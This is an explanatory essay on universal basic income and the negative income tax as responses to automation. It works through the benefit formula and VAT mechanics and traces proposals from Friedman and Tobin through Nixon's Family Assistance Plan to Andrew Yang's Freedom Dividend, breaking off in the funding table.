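# Universal basic income and the negative income tax as responses to automation: the Yang proposal and its economic case

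## What a basic income, a negative income tax and a value-added tax are

Most households live on wages. If machines take over much of the paid work, the people who used to do it will need an income from somewhere else. The government could send them cash.

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, or every adult, with no income test or work requirement. A negative income tax (NIT), which the economist Milton Friedman proposed in 1962, pays people whose income is below a set level and withdraws the payment gradually as they earn. The best-known recent UBI proposal is the "Freedom Dividend" of Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. Cooney (2019) reported for PBS that Yang wanted to pay every American adult $1,000 a month, largely from a new 10 percent value-added tax (VAT). A VAT is a tax on consumption that firms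 pay at each stage of production on the value added at that stage.

People disagree about how large a payment must be to count as a UBI. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, reserve the name for a payment that is large enough to live on, shrinks slowly or not at all as earnings rise, and goes to a large part of the population. Philippe Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght, who defend the idea in a book, would count a small payment too. By the stricter definition, no rich country had tried a UBI, even as a pilot, when Hoynes and Rothstein wrote. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend out of oil revenue, but in recent years it had been only $1,000 to $2,000.

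### The guarantee, the phase-out rate and the break-even point

Both kinds of payment fit one formula:

net payment = G − tY

A negative income tax (NIT) pays a person G − tY. G is the guarantee, the amount that a person with no other income receives, and Y is the person's other income. In an NIT, t is the phase-out rate, the share of each extra dollar earned that the government takes back by reducing the payment. Moffitt (1981) wrote the benefit this way in *The negative income tax* when summing up the American experiments with such plans. The payment reaches zero at an income of G/t, called the break-even point.

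Suppose the guarantee is $8,400 a year and the phase-out rate is 40 percent. The break-even point is then $8,400 / 0.40, or $21,000.

| Person | Earnings | Net payment | Income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no job | $0 | $8,400 | $8,400 |
| Part-time cashier | $15,000 | $2,400 | $17,400 |
| Worker at the break-even point | $21,000 | $0 | $21,000 |
| Electrician | $48,000 | −$10,800 | $37,200 |

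The minus sign in the last row means that the electrician pays tax. In the simplest NIT, the same rate applies above the break-even point, so people above it help fund the payments to people below it. The University of Wisconsin's Institute for Research on Poverty publishes a description of the pure scheme as a mirror image of the ordinary income tax, in which everyone files the same return and those below the threshold get a payment instead of a bill. If a government charged a different rate above the break-even point, the formula would hold only below it.

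Under a UBI, the electrician also gets the $8,400, and the government recovers the money through taxes. If the tax is a flat 40 percent of income, t is the tax rate and each person ends up with the same amount as in the table. This is why Hoynes and Rothstein treat an NIT and a UBI with a flat tax as equivalent in an accounting sense.

Any two of the guarantee, the rate and the break-even point determine the third. Raising the guarantee to $12,600 and keeping the rate at 40 percent moves the break-even point up to $31,500. Keeping the guarantee at $8,400 and cutting the rate to 28 percent moves it up to $30,000. In both cases, more people receive money and fewer pay in.

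### What an extra dollar of pay is worth

A person's marginal tax rate is the share of an additional dollar earned that they lose to taxes and reduced benefits. If the cashier in the example earns another $1,000, the NIT payment falls by $400 and the cashier is $600 better off. Under the NIT alone, the marginal tax rate equals the phase-out rate of 40 percent.

But most poor households get help from more than one programme, and the phase-out rates add up. Food stamps are a means-tested benefit, which the government pays only to people whose income or wealth is below a limit. Hoynes and Rothstein put the food stamp phase-out rate at 30 percent. A cashier who drew both benefits would lose roughly 70 cents of the next dollar, before any payroll tax. At a phase-out rate of 100 percent, extra work brings in nothing until the worker earns enough to leave the programme. Moffitt (2003), in *The Negative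 Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy*, notes that most American welfare programmes once worked like this because policymakers gave little thought to incentives.

Economists distinguish two reasons why a cash payment might lead people to work less. The income effect is that people with more money can afford more free time. The substitution effect is that when an extra hour of work pays less, people give up less by taking an hour off. A UBI has no phase-out, so the payment itself produces only the income effect, but the tax that funds it adds a substitution effect.

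Compared with no payment at all, both effects of an NIT push recipients towards less work. The comparison between two NITs is less clear. Suppose the government raises the phase-out rate in the example from 40 to 50 percent. The cashier's payment drops from $2,400 to $900. Being $1,500 poorer is a reason to work more, but keeping 50 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60 is a reason to work less. Economic theory does not settle which effect is larger, as Moffitt points out, so the answer has to come from evidence.

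### Gross and net cost

Gross cost is the sum of all the payments. Net cost is that sum minus the taxes recipients pay to finance the payments. The difference can be very large.

Suppose a country's three inhabitants are a person with no job, a cashier and an electrician. A UBI of $8,400 each has a gross cost of $25,200. A 40 percent income tax collects $6,000 from the cashier and $19,200 from the electrician, which also comes to $25,200 because the earnings in this example were chosen to make the totals match. But the cashier's $6,000 only cancels part of the cashier's own $8,400, and the first $8,400 of the electrician's tax cancels the electrician's own UBI. Subtracting those two sums leaves a net cost of $10,800, which is the amount transferred from the electrician to the other two.

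The net cost measures how much a plan redistributes. How high tax rates must go depends on the gross cost, because the government has to raise all of it, from new taxes or from cuts elsewhere. In the three-person country, the net cost is less than half the gross cost, but the electrician still loses 40 cents of every extra dollar.

### A value-added tax, followed through three firms

A value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on what people spend rather than what they earn. *Consumption Tax Trends 2024*, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines it as a broad tax on household consumption that is "collected -but not borne- by businesses". Over 170 countries have a VAT, and the United States is the only OECD member without one.

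The Peter G. Peterson Foundation (2026), an American group concerned with the federal budget, illustrates how a value-added tax works with a baseball bat and a 10 percent rate. Before tax, a lumber company sells wood to a manufacturer for $25, the manufacturer makes a bat and sells it to a shop for $75, and the shop sells it to a customer for $100.

| Firm | Price before tax | VAT it charges | VAT it reclaims | VAT it hands over |
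|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumber company | $25.00 | $2.50 | $0.00 | $2.50 |
| Bat manufacturer | $75.00 | $7.50 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Shop | $100.00 | $10.00 | $7.50 | $2.50 |

The manufacturer pays the lumber company $27.50, of which $2.50 is VAT, and bills the shop $82.50, of which $7.50 is VAT. It subtracts the $2.50 it paid from the $7.50 it charged and sends the government $5, which is 10 percent of the $50 it added to the value of the wood. Together, the three firms send the government $10, the same amount a 10 percent retail sales tax would have raised.

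Collecting VAT in stages gives firms a reason to make sure that their suppliers record each sale, because a firm can reclaim the tax only if it holds a proper invoice. The Tax Policy Center (2024), a Washington research group, explains that this credit leaves no net tax on sales between firms.

The customer pays $110 and cannot reclaim any of the tax. The shop takes in $110, pays the manufacturer $82.50 and the government $2.50, and keeps $25, the same as it would have kept without a VAT. If prices rise by the full amount of the tax, the customer bears all of it, even though businesses send the money to the government.

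Prices may not rise by the full amount of the tax. If the shop fears losing customers and charges $105, the price before tax is $95.45 and the VAT is $9.55. The customer then bears $5 of the tax and the shop bears $4.55 through a smaller margin. The OECD notes that the split depends on how sensitive buyers are to price and how sellers compete. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Who would bear the burden of a VAT?*, theory and evidence suggest that prices would rise, but household income loses the same buying power whether prices go up or pay goes down.

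The formula for the net payment still works if Y stands for spending instead of income. With an annual guarantee of $8,400 and a 10 percent VAT that consumers bear in full, a person breaks even at $84,000 of pre-tax spending a year, including spending from the payment itself. Anyone who spends less comes out ahead, but the formula doesn't show whether the tax would raise enough to cover everyone's payment.

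VAT and income tax rates are not directly comparable, because governments quote a VAT as a share of the price before tax and an income tax as a share of pay before tax. A 10 percent VAT adds $10 to a $100 purchase, which is 9.1 percent of the $110 the customer spends. The VAT also lowers the reward for work, since each extra dollar of pay buys about 9 percent less.

### Why a VAT looks regressive, and when it looks less so

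A tax is regressive if it takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, and progressive if it takes a larger share from the rich. Under a 10 percent VAT on everything, a household that takes in $22,000 a year and spends it all, including the tax, pays $2,000 in VAT, or 9.1 percent of its income. A household that takes in $220,000 and spends half pays $10,000, or 4.5 percent. The tax is therefore regressive when measured against one year's income.

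As a share of spending, both households pay 9.1 percent. The richer one will also pay the tax on its savings when it spends them. Yearly income is a poor guide to living standards for some people. A retired couple drawing down their savings may spend far more than their income, so a VAT they can comfortably afford will look like a heavy burden when measured against that income. For reasons like these, Thomas (2022), in *Reassessing the regressivity of the VAT*, argued for measuring the tax against expenditure, and found it roughly proportional or slightly progressive in most of 27 OECD countries.

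That result depends heavily on measuring the tax against spending, however. A VAT with a single rate and no exemptions takes the same share of everyone's spending by definition, so only exemptions and reduced rates can make it progressive or regressive by that measure. Comparing the tax with lifetime income is a middle course, and it still shows some regressivity. The Tax Policy Center reports estimates by Eric Toder, Jim Nunns and Joseph Rosenberg, who used a method closer to lifetime burdens and found that a broad 5 percent VAT would cost the poorest fifth of households 3.9 percent of their after-tax income and the top 1 percent 2.5 percent. Part of the reason is that rich households get more of their income from investments, and a VAT does not tax the return on new investment.

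All of these figures cover only the tax. A plan that pays for a cash grant with a regressive VAT can still be progressive overall.

### How a VAT differs from a tax on robots or on profits

If the bat manufacturer buys an automatic carving machine for $20,000, a 10 percent VAT adds $2,000 to the bill. The manufacturer then reclaims it all, so the tax does not make the machine more expensive. With a 10 percent robot tax, it pays $2,000 and cannot reclaim it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make the same distinction in *The future of tax policy*: a tax on owning or running robots, or on computing power, falls on productive equipment and discourages firms from buying it. A tax on what a robot does for a consumer, such as delivering a parcel, is a consumption tax and works like a VAT.

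A VAT falls on a firm's wages as well as its profits, while a profits tax falls only on profits. Value added is a firm's sales minus its purchases from other firms, which equals its wages (including other compensation such as health insurance) plus its profits (Tax Policy Center, *What is a VAT?*, 2024). Suppose the manufacturer's $50 of value added per bat consists of $35 in wages and $15 in profit. A 10 percent profits tax raises $1.50 per bat, and a 10 percent payroll tax raises $3.50. If the machine cuts wages to $10 and raises profit to $40, leaving aside what the machine cost, the profits tax raises $4 and the payroll tax raises $1. A 10 percent VAT raises $5 in both cases, so its revenue does not fall when a firm replaces its workers, and the firm does not pay more for having replaced them.

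Countries usually charge VAT on imports and refund it on exports, so the tax depends on where the customer lives, not on where the seller reports its profit.

A VAT at a constant rate doesn't reduce the return to saving, whereas a tax on interest does. With a 10 percent VAT, someone with $110 can buy $100 worth of goods today. If they put the money in a bank at 5 percent instead, next year they will have $115.50, enough to buy $105 worth of goods. They still earn 5 percent by waiting, whereas a 20 percent tax on the interest would cut that to 4 percent. But wealth that people already own when the VAT is introduced buys about 9 percent less. This example illustrates a result that *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) relies on, that a consumption tax at a constant rate is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a tax on the capital that exists when the tax begins.

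## The negative income tax, from Friedman to the 1968 economists' statement and Nixon

The early case for a cash floor had little to do with automation. Lady Juliet Rhys-Williams, a British Liberal politician, objected to unemployment benefits that stopped as soon as the recipient took a job, because a low-paid worker might then gain almost nothing by working. In *Something to Look Forward To* (1943), she proposed that the state pay the same weekly sum to people with and without jobs and recover the money through a flat income tax. This was close to a UBI, except that people who could work had to be available for work.

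The American economist George Stigler reached a similar idea while writing about the minimum wage. In a 1946 article he argued that hourly pay is an unreliable guide to which families are poor, since a low-paid worker may live in a comfortable household and a better-paid one may get only a few hours a week. He suggested extending the income tax to the lowest incomes with negative rates, graduated so that a family would still gain by earning more. Milton Friedman, later Stigler's colleague at the University of Chicago, had already sketched his own version. According to *Welfare without the Welfare State*, a history of the proposal, Friedman wrote the first draft while working at the US Treasury early in the Second World War.

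### Friedman's version

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) thought private charity was in many ways the better remedy for poverty, so he first had to justify government action. He argued that a person distressed by poverty benefits when it falls, whoever pays, so many people might be willing to give only if everyone else gave too. In a large, impersonal society, only taxes can provide that assurance. He left the amount to whatever taxpayers were willing to impose on themselves.

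Friedman's mechanism used the existing income tax. At the time, each person could earn $600 before owing tax, leaving deductions aside. He proposed paying anyone who earned less than this a fraction of the shortfall. At a rate of 50 percent, a person $100 short would receive $50, and a person with no income would receive $300.

In the formula G − tY, this means a phase-out rate of 50 percent, a guarantee of $300 and a break-even point of $600. Friedman took the break-even point from the tax code's exemption and then chose the rate, so the guarantee had to be the rate times the exemption. He believed 50 percent was the highest feasible rate, and at that rate the poorest person would get half of an amount that the tax code already treated as too small to tax.

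Friedman argued that a negative income tax would provide cash, the most useful form of help for the recipient. Aid would go to people because they were poor, not because they were farmers, old or members of a union. The tax authorities could run the scheme alongside the income tax, and its cost would be visible. He admitted that the payment would weaken the incentive to work, as any aid does, but noted that an extra dollar of earnings would always leave the recipient with more to spend, which was not true of a scheme that topped everyone up to a fixed minimum.

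Friedman wanted the negative income tax to replace what he called the "rag bag" of existing programmes. He estimated that the government spent $33 billion on these in 1961, enough to have paid nearly $6,000 to each household in the poorest tenth and raised them above the national average income. He calculated that raising the poorest fifth to the income of the household just above them would cost less than half of the $33 billion.

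This arithmetic makes the proposal look better than it was in two ways. The $33 billion included farm price supports and Social Security pensions, which went to retired people at every level of income, so much of the money was never meant for the poor. The "less than half" figure is the cost of filling the gap exactly, which implies a phase-out rate of 100 percent, the design Friedman had just rejected. With the same floor and a 50 percent rate, the break-even point would be twice as high and payments would reach many households above the poorest fifth.

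Friedman thought the main danger was political. A majority might vote itself subsidies at the expense of a minority, and a scheme that made the transfer so explicit might encourage this. In 1962 his only answer was the self-restraint of voters. *The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals* (Peel, 1967), a survey for Congress by a Library of Congress analyst, reports that he had changed his mind a few years later. He now thought that a general scheme tied to the income tax was less likely to grow out of hand than programmes for particular groups, because it would remove the excuse that each new programme was "needed" to help someone.

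### Tobin's version and the price of generosity

James Tobin, a Yale economist who disagreed with Friedman politically, also thought that American welfare discouraged work and missed many of the poor. But he set the guarantee first and calculated the break-even point from it. In his 1966 example, each family member was entitled to $400 a year, and the government reduced the family's payment by a third of its earnings. A family of five would have a guarantee of $2,000 and a break-even point of $6,000. Under Friedman's method, the same family would have a guarantee of $1,850 and a break-even point of $3,700.

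Peel set the two schemes side by side. The table shows what a family of five would have had left in a year.

| Earnings | Existing tax law | Friedman | Tobin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $1,850 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,350 | $2,667 |
| $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,350 | $4,000 |
| $4,000 | $3,958 | $3,958 | $4,667 |
| $6,000 | $5,662 | $5,662 | $6,000 |

The two guarantees are only $150 apart. The larger difference is for families earning $3,000 or $4,000, who would be more than $600 a year better off under Tobin's plan. Under the ordinary tax schedule, a family whose earnings rose just above $6,000 would suddenly have owed over $300. Tobin therefore let families pay a third of each dollar above $6,000 until that equaled the ordinary tax, at about $7,960.

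Peel reported gross costs of $7 billion to $9 billion a year for Friedman's plan and $14 billion for Tobin's. Tobin expected his plan to save a large part of the roughly $5 billion that governments spent on public assistance. An estimated $3.2 billion of his plan's payments would have gone to families who were not officially poor. Tobin did not think $400 a head was adequate. He would have liked a payment large enough for people to rent homes at market prices and buy their own medical insurance, which he thought might cost $25 billion.

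Critics at the time saw that the formula prevents a plan from combining a decent guarantee, a low phase-out rate, little spending on people who are not poor and a small budget. The economist George Hildebrand, whose figures Peel reprinted, compared the plans with the welfare they were supposed to replace. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash programme for poor families, then paid an average of $420 a person a year. Friedman's plan would have paid $375 and Tobin's $400. People with disabilities, who received an average of $1,012 under their own programme, would have received $450 to $800 under Friedman's plan and $400 under Tobin's.

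Replacing existing welfare with a negative income tax would have reduced the benefits of many people who already had help. The people welfare left out stood to gain. Only about a quarter of poor Americans received public assistance in 1965, and working couples with low wages mostly got nothing.

The negative income tax also faced practical objections. Taxes are settled once a year, but a family with no money needs help immediately, and poor families' incomes are often hard to predict. The government also has to decide whether a student living away from home is a separate household, and whether a person with little income and a valuable farm is poor. Tobin took up these questions with two other tax economists, Joseph Pechman and Peter Mieszkowski, in *Is a Negative Income Tax Practical?* (1967). They thought the government could pay in either of two ways. It could send families the net amount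 based on a declaration of expected income, or it could send every family the full guarantee and withhold an offsetting tax from its other earnings, letting families opt out of both. The second method is effectively a universal payment, though each family ends up with the same amount under either method.

### Where automation came in

Neither Friedman nor Tobin relied on any forecast about technology. Others argued that machines would make a guaranteed income unavoidable, most famously in a memorandum that the 26 members of the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964. They included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal (who signed with reservations), the car worker and writer James Boggs, and Michael Harrington, whose book *The Other America* had drawn attention to poverty. The three revolutions were in weapons, human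 rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

The signers argued that people in an industrial economy get the right to consume by holding a job, and that this works as long as people and machines compete for employment on roughly equal terms. In their account, once machines can produce almost unlimited output with little human help, displaced workers lose their wages and fall back on small government payments. They then buy less, so firms produce less and other workers lose their jobs too. The economy could make enough for everyone but would have no way of distributing it. The signers concluded that society should provide everyone with "an adequate income as a matter of right", in place of unemployment insurance and relief.

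As evidence, the committee noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the historical average, while unemployment stayed at or above 5.5 percent. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none, about twice the official count, which left out people who had stopped looking. It credited private industry's own efforts with only 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs the economy had added between 1957 and 1962.

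The White House replied politely, mentioning the war on poverty and a planned commission on technological change. The commission reported in 1966 that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general, and it blamed the unemployment of the early 1960s on weak demand. The fall in unemployment to about 3.6 percent in 1968 supported this view. Spending on the Vietnam War caused some of the fall, and the 1964 signers had said that military budgets were hiding the problem, but there was no sign of the permanent jobless class they had described. The signers had also drawn on years right after a recession, when output per hour usually rises quickly. The commission still wanted Congress to study a negative income tax seriously, because it expected some people to stay poor even at full employment.

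Robert Theobald, a consulting economist who signed the memorandum, had a detailed plan. As Peel described it, each adult would be entitled to $1,050 a year and each child to $650, or $3,400 for a couple with two children. People with other income would keep 10 percent of it as a premium, which is a phase-out rate of 90 percent. To Friedman, such a rate would have defeated the purpose. Theobald thought the work incentive hardly mattered because there would soon be few jobs to take, and he included the premium mainly for fairness and to make the plan acceptable. He also wanted a constitutional right to the income, since a government that could withhold it from people with no other means of support might become tyrannical.

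Unlike the others, Theobald's plan therefore depended on his forecast. A 90 percent rate removes nearly all the reward for low-paid work if jobs remain plentiful. But if jobs do disappear, Friedman's $1,500 for a family of four is far too little, because his plan assumes most recipients can add to it by earning.

Some mainstream economists accepted a milder version of the link between automation and income maintenance. Harold Groves, a specialist in taxation at the University of Wisconsin, remarked in 1968 that automation made income maintenance necessary, by taking away wages, and feasible, by producing the wealth to replace them. But the economists' statement he signed that year did not include automation among its reasons.

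### The economists' statement of 1968

In May 1968 five economists published a statement urging Congress to adopt a national system of income guarantees and supplements. The sponsors were Tobin, John Kenneth Galbraith of Harvard, Paul Samuelson of MIT, and Robert Lampman and Harold Watts of Wisconsin. The text in the record of that year's congressional hearings on income maintenance lists at least 1,228 economists at 143 institutions.

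The economists who signed the 1968 statement complained that public assistance and social insurance left out millions of people in need and often penalised work and saving. They wrote that the country would not have met its responsibility until everyone had "an income no less than the officially recognized definition of poverty", a passage quoted in Jacobin's *Nixon's Basic Income Plan* (2016). They did not endorse a particular plan, but said that any workable one had to base payments only on need, as measured by income and family size, and reduce them by only a fraction of what a family earned.

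The 1968 statement describes an NIT, not a payment to everyone, so it supports a UBI less than people often suggest. Andrew Yang's campaign website called it a letter to Richard Nixon, but the economists addressed it to Congress while Johnson was still president. The Harvard economist Gregory Mankiw has also cited it in support of a universal payment. Friedman, the NIT's most famous advocate, apparently did not sign it, since the printed list does not include him among the signers from Chicago.

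Yang's reading still has some merit. *Welfare without the Welfare State* quotes Friedman's later statement that a basic income was "simply another way to introduce a negative income tax", provided that it came with an income tax with no exemption. An economist who wanted that result in 1968 could have accepted either method of payment. But a different tax would change who gains and who loses, so it would be a stretch to count the 1,228 signatures as support for a plan with a different tax and a different rule about who gets the money.

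The signers also left open how generous the system should be. Peel put the official poverty line at about $3,200 for a family of four. With a guarantee at that level and a 50 percent phase-out rate, the break-even point would have been $6,400. Median family income was about $8,600, so a large share of American families would have received money. Tobin's example guaranteed a family of four $1,600. It is hard to know how many signers saw a poverty-line guarantee as a plan for that year and how many saw it as a goal.

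### Hazlitt's objection

Not all libertarians and free-market conservatives agreed with Friedman. Henry Hazlitt, for many years an economics columnist at *Newsweek*, thought that a guaranteed income would destroy low earners' incentive to support themselves, and that the negative income tax was a milder form of the same thing. A text on the subject from the Mises Institute, which promotes free-market economics, uses a poverty line of $3,000 a year (about $58 a week) for each household and a subsidy rate of 50 percent.

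The formula shows how far the objection holds. Leaving out ordinary taxes, the table compares three schemes at those figures: a guarantee that tops up any lower income to $58, Friedman's method, and a negative income tax with the guarantee raised to $58.

| Weekly pay | Gap filled to $58 | $29 guarantee, 50% rate | $58 guarantee, 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $58 | $29 | $58 |
| $40 | $58 | $49 | $78 |
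| $60 | $60 | $60 | $88 |

Hazlitt's complaint is correct for the straight guarantee, under which a person who takes a $40 job gains nothing and a person who takes a $60 job gains $2 for a week's work. Under Friedman's method the $40 job is worth $20, half of what it would be worth with no aid, so Hazlitt was also right that the plan weakens the incentive to work. But he was comparing it with a country that had no welfare. The AFDC rules of the early 1960s commonly meant a phase-out rate of 100 percent, so a 50 percent rate would have strengthened the incentive for a mother on AFDC to take a job, while weakening it for a working couple who had been getting no aid. Whether people as a whole would work less depends on how many there are in each group and how strongly they respond. The federal government began to test this in 1968 with the first of four field experiments. *A Retrospective on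 the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (Levine, Watts and colleagues, 2024) reviews them.

The last column is a bigger problem for Friedman. Nobody could live on $29 a week for long, and voters who had accepted the principle of a floor might well ask why it was only half the poverty line. Raising the floor to $58 while keeping the 50 percent rate moves the break-even point from $58 to $116 a week. Raising the rate instead makes Hazlitt's objection stronger again.

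Murray Rothbard, a more radical libertarian, disliked the efficiency that Friedman was proud of. In *For a New Liberty*, he complained that a negative income tax would make the dole easy and automatic. He thought the trouble of getting welfare was one of the few things limiting it.

### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

By the late 1960s the general idea of a guaranteed income had broad support. The Ripon Society, a group of young Republicans, had published a plan, and so had Edward Schwartz, a professor of social work who thought Friedman had sacrificed adequate benefits for the sake of incentives. A panel of business leaders appointed by New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, had proposed something similar, according to Remapping Debate's *The rise and fall of guaranteed income*. A federal commission set up by President Johnson recommended a guaranteed income in 1969. The sociologist Brian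 Steensland told Remapping Debate, for *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun*, that policy experts, academics and activists across the political spectrum agreed for a time that it was "a pretty good idea".

They did not agree on the numbers. These are the plans for a family of four.

| Plan | Guarantee | Phase-out rate | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | $1,500 | 50% | $3,000 |
| Tobin | $1,600 | 33⅓% | $4,800 |
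| Nixon, 1969 | $1,600 | 50% after the first $720 | $3,920 |
| Federal commission, 1969 | $2,400 | 50% | $4,800 |
| Ripon Society | $2,750 | 50% | $5,500 |
| Schwartz | $3,200 | 50% | $6,400 |
| Theobald | $3,400 | 90% | $3,778 |

Nixon announced his Family Assistance Plan on television in August 1969. Only families with children would qualify. A family of four with no other income would get $1,600 a year, plus food stamps. The family could earn $720, an allowance for the costs of going to work, before the payment began to shrink. Each further dollar earned would reduce the payment by 50 cents. Parents who could work, except mothers of young children, would have to accept a job or training. A parent who refused would lose their own share of the payment but not the children's.

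Nixon's plan had an income test, a work requirement and nothing for childless adults, so Jacobin stretches the term when it calls the plan a basic income. Nixon denied that it was a guaranteed income. The work requirement was partly a response to doubts inside the White House, where Martin Anderson, an adviser who opposed the plan, had circulated an account of Speenhamland, an English system that began in 1795. It topped up labourers' wages according to the price of bread, and its critics blamed it for idleness and falling pay.

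The plan's new feature was help for the working poor. AFDC mostly supported single mothers, and in many states a family could not get it if an employable father lived at home, so a man with a low wage might do better for his children by leaving. The plan would have paid both kinds of family, on the same terms in each state. It changed work incentives less than it appeared to. Amendments that Congress passed in 1967, which Peel described in the 1968 revision of the survey, had already cut the phase-out rate from 100 percent to about 67 by requiring states to ignore the first $30 of an AFDC recipient's monthly earnings and a third of the rest.

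The House of Representatives passed the plan on 16 April 1970 by 243 votes to 155. It then went to the Senate Finance Committee, where opponents attacked it for opposite reasons.

Conservatives objected that Nixon's plan would roughly double the number of people receiving aid and put millions of working families on welfare. The most damaging criticism came from John Williams, a Republican senator from Delaware, who asked officials to add up everything a poor family might lose as it earned more. Besides the plan's 50 percent reduction in benefits for each added dollar of earnings, the family would get fewer food stamps, pay more rent in public housing, and at some point lose free medical care altogether. In some cities, a family that earned much more would end up no better off. The administration had defended the plan as a way to make work pay, so it had no good reply and had to take the bill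 back for changes.

On the left, the National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented welfare recipients, demanded $5,500 for a family of four. Most northern states already paid far more than the plan's $1,600. The bill would have made them keep up much of the difference, but recipients there had little to gain and had reason to fear its work requirement. The families who stood to gain most lived in the South, where benefits were lowest, yet several southern senators were among the plan's firmest opponents. In November 1970 the Senate Finance Committee voted it down 10 to 6, with some liberals joining the conservatives.

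In 1971 the House passed a revised version of Nixon's bill, with a $2,400 guarantee that replaced food stamps and a phase-out rate of two-thirds. The higher guarantee was meant to appeal to liberals and the higher rate to people worried about cost, but the Senate rejected this version too in 1972.

Congress kept only the part of the bill for people who were not expected to work. Supplemental Security Income, passed in October 1972, guaranteed elderly, blind and disabled people with low incomes a federal minimum income of $140 a month when payments began in 1974. Benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above a small exempt amount. The program is an NIT in design, limited to the groups for whom work incentives matter least.

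Russell Long, the Louisiana Democrat who chaired the Finance Committee, disliked the idea of paying people who did not work and proposed a wage bonus for the working poor instead. In 1975 Congress adopted a version of it as the Earned Income Tax Credit. Parents received 10 cents for each dollar they earned up to $4,000, for a maximum credit of $400, which then shrank to zero at $8,000. If the credit is larger than the tax a family owes, the government pays the family the difference.

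Moffitt calls the earned income tax credit, after its expansion in the 1990s, a kind of negative income tax on a scale that Friedman never imagined. The credit resembles a negative income tax in how it is paid and how it shrinks as income rises, but it works the opposite way for people with no earnings, who get nothing. A worker who loses a job to a machine therefore also loses the credit once the wages stop.

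## Andrew Yang's case for the Freedom Dividend

Andrew Yang designed the Freedom Dividend for people whose jobs machines had taken. Before he ran for president he founded Venture for America, a fellowship that helped young entrepreneurs start businesses in American cities. In Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), an interview about his book *The War on Normal People*, he said that automation had hit places like Detroit, Cleveland and St. Louis hard, and that the new businesses mostly hired small numbers of engineers and college graduates.

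### The forecast

Yang thought that technology could take the jobs of one in three American workers within 12 years, and that new jobs would not appear fast enough or in large enough numbers to replace them. *The Freedom Dividend, Defined* (Yang 2020), the questions and answers on his campaign website, first described a third of workers as "at risk" of losing their jobs, then cited a prediction that a third would lose them. The second claim is much stronger, because a machine may be able to do a job for years before it is cheap enough for an employer to buy.

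Most of Yang's evidence concerned jobs that had already been lost. By his figures, manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million to 12 million between 2000 and 2015, and automation caused 80 percent of the loss, or 4 million jobs. He thought the low unemployment rate was misleading because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Only 62.9 percent of adults had a job or were looking for one, and 95 million were outside the workforce. But the 95 million included students and pensioners, and the participation rate falls as a population ages, so neither number isolates the effect of automation. The campaign's claim that one in five working-age men were out of the workforce is better evidence of a problem, though it doesn't show the cause.

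Yang's main example of the next jobs to be automated was truck driving. The country had 3.5 million truck drivers, 94 percent of them men, with an average age of 49. The campaign counted another 12 million people working in the truck stops and motels that serve them. Yang put the incentive to automate trucking at $168 billion a year, which in his view explained why so many talented people were working on it. Many drivers own their trucks, and he worried that they might block highways with them if the change went badly.

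At a town hall that The Washington Times (2019) covered, he added retail, call-centre and fast-food jobs to the list. One in ten Americans worked in retail, and he expected 30 percent of shopping malls to close. By "robots" he mostly meant software, including the online shops that take customers away from malls.

Yang expected job losses from automation to come unevenly. On his website, he predicted that firms would make their cuts in the next downturn, replacing customer service departments with AI and asking why their accounting and legal bills were so high. Productivity would then jump because fewer people were doing the same work, and public services would face new demands just as tax revenue fell.

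### Who would have received what

Every US citizen over 18 would have received $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year, starting in January 2021, regardless of income, employment or location. Children and non-citizens would have received nothing. The campaign thought that adjusting the payment for local prices would add bureaucracy, and that a flat amount would encourage people to move to cheaper places.

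According to Inverse's *This Presidential Hopeful Wants to Save America From an A.I. Takeover*, people who had not finished high school would have had to wait until they were 20 to receive the dividend under an early version of the plan. Yang also wanted a separate currency of "digital social credits" for people who volunteered at a shelter or coached a children's team.

People who already received certain benefits would have had to choose between those benefits and the dividend. Yang gave the example of someone who gets $700 a month in benefits, who could switch and be $300 a month better off. A neighbour with no benefits would gain the full $1,000, while someone whose benefits came to $1,100 could keep them and gain nothing. The Yang 2020 campaign expected some people with larger benefits to take the cash anyway, because it came with no conditions.

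The campaign set out the rules for Social Security, disability and veterans' benefits. The UBI advocate Santens gave a longer list that covers most of the rest in *There is no policy proposal more progressive than Andrew Yang's Freedom Dividend*.

| Benefit | Under the Freedom Dividend |
|---|---|
| Social Security retirement pension | Paid on top |
| Social Security Disability Insurance, earned through past work | Paid on top |
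| Veterans' disability benefits | Paid on top |
| Unemployment insurance and housing assistance | Paid on top |
| Supplemental Security Income, for elderly or disabled people with low incomes | Choose one |
| Food stamps, cash welfare for families, and food aid for mothers and infants | Choose one |
| Medicare and Medicaid | Unchanged |

The campaign said people could collect their pensions on top of the dividend because they had paid into Social Security all their lives and the money was already theirs. Disability insurance also depends on a person's work record, but Yang had not always treated it the same way. In the 2018 interview, he counted it and housing aid as spending that would overlap with the dividend.

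### Where the money would come from

Yang put the headline cost at about $2 trillion a year. Others thought it would be higher, and *Andrew Yang's universal basic income proposal, explained* (Jacobson, 2019) quotes an economist who said the programme would distribute "well over $2 trillion". The campaign named four funding sources.

| Source | The campaign's yearly figure |
|---|---|
| Current spending | $500–600 billion now spent on welfare, food stamps, disability and similar programmes, plus $100–200 billion or more saved on health care, prisons and homelessness |
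| A 10 percent VAT | $800 billion |
| Tax revenue from economic growth | $800–900 billion |
| Taxes on top earners and pollution | The remaining balance |

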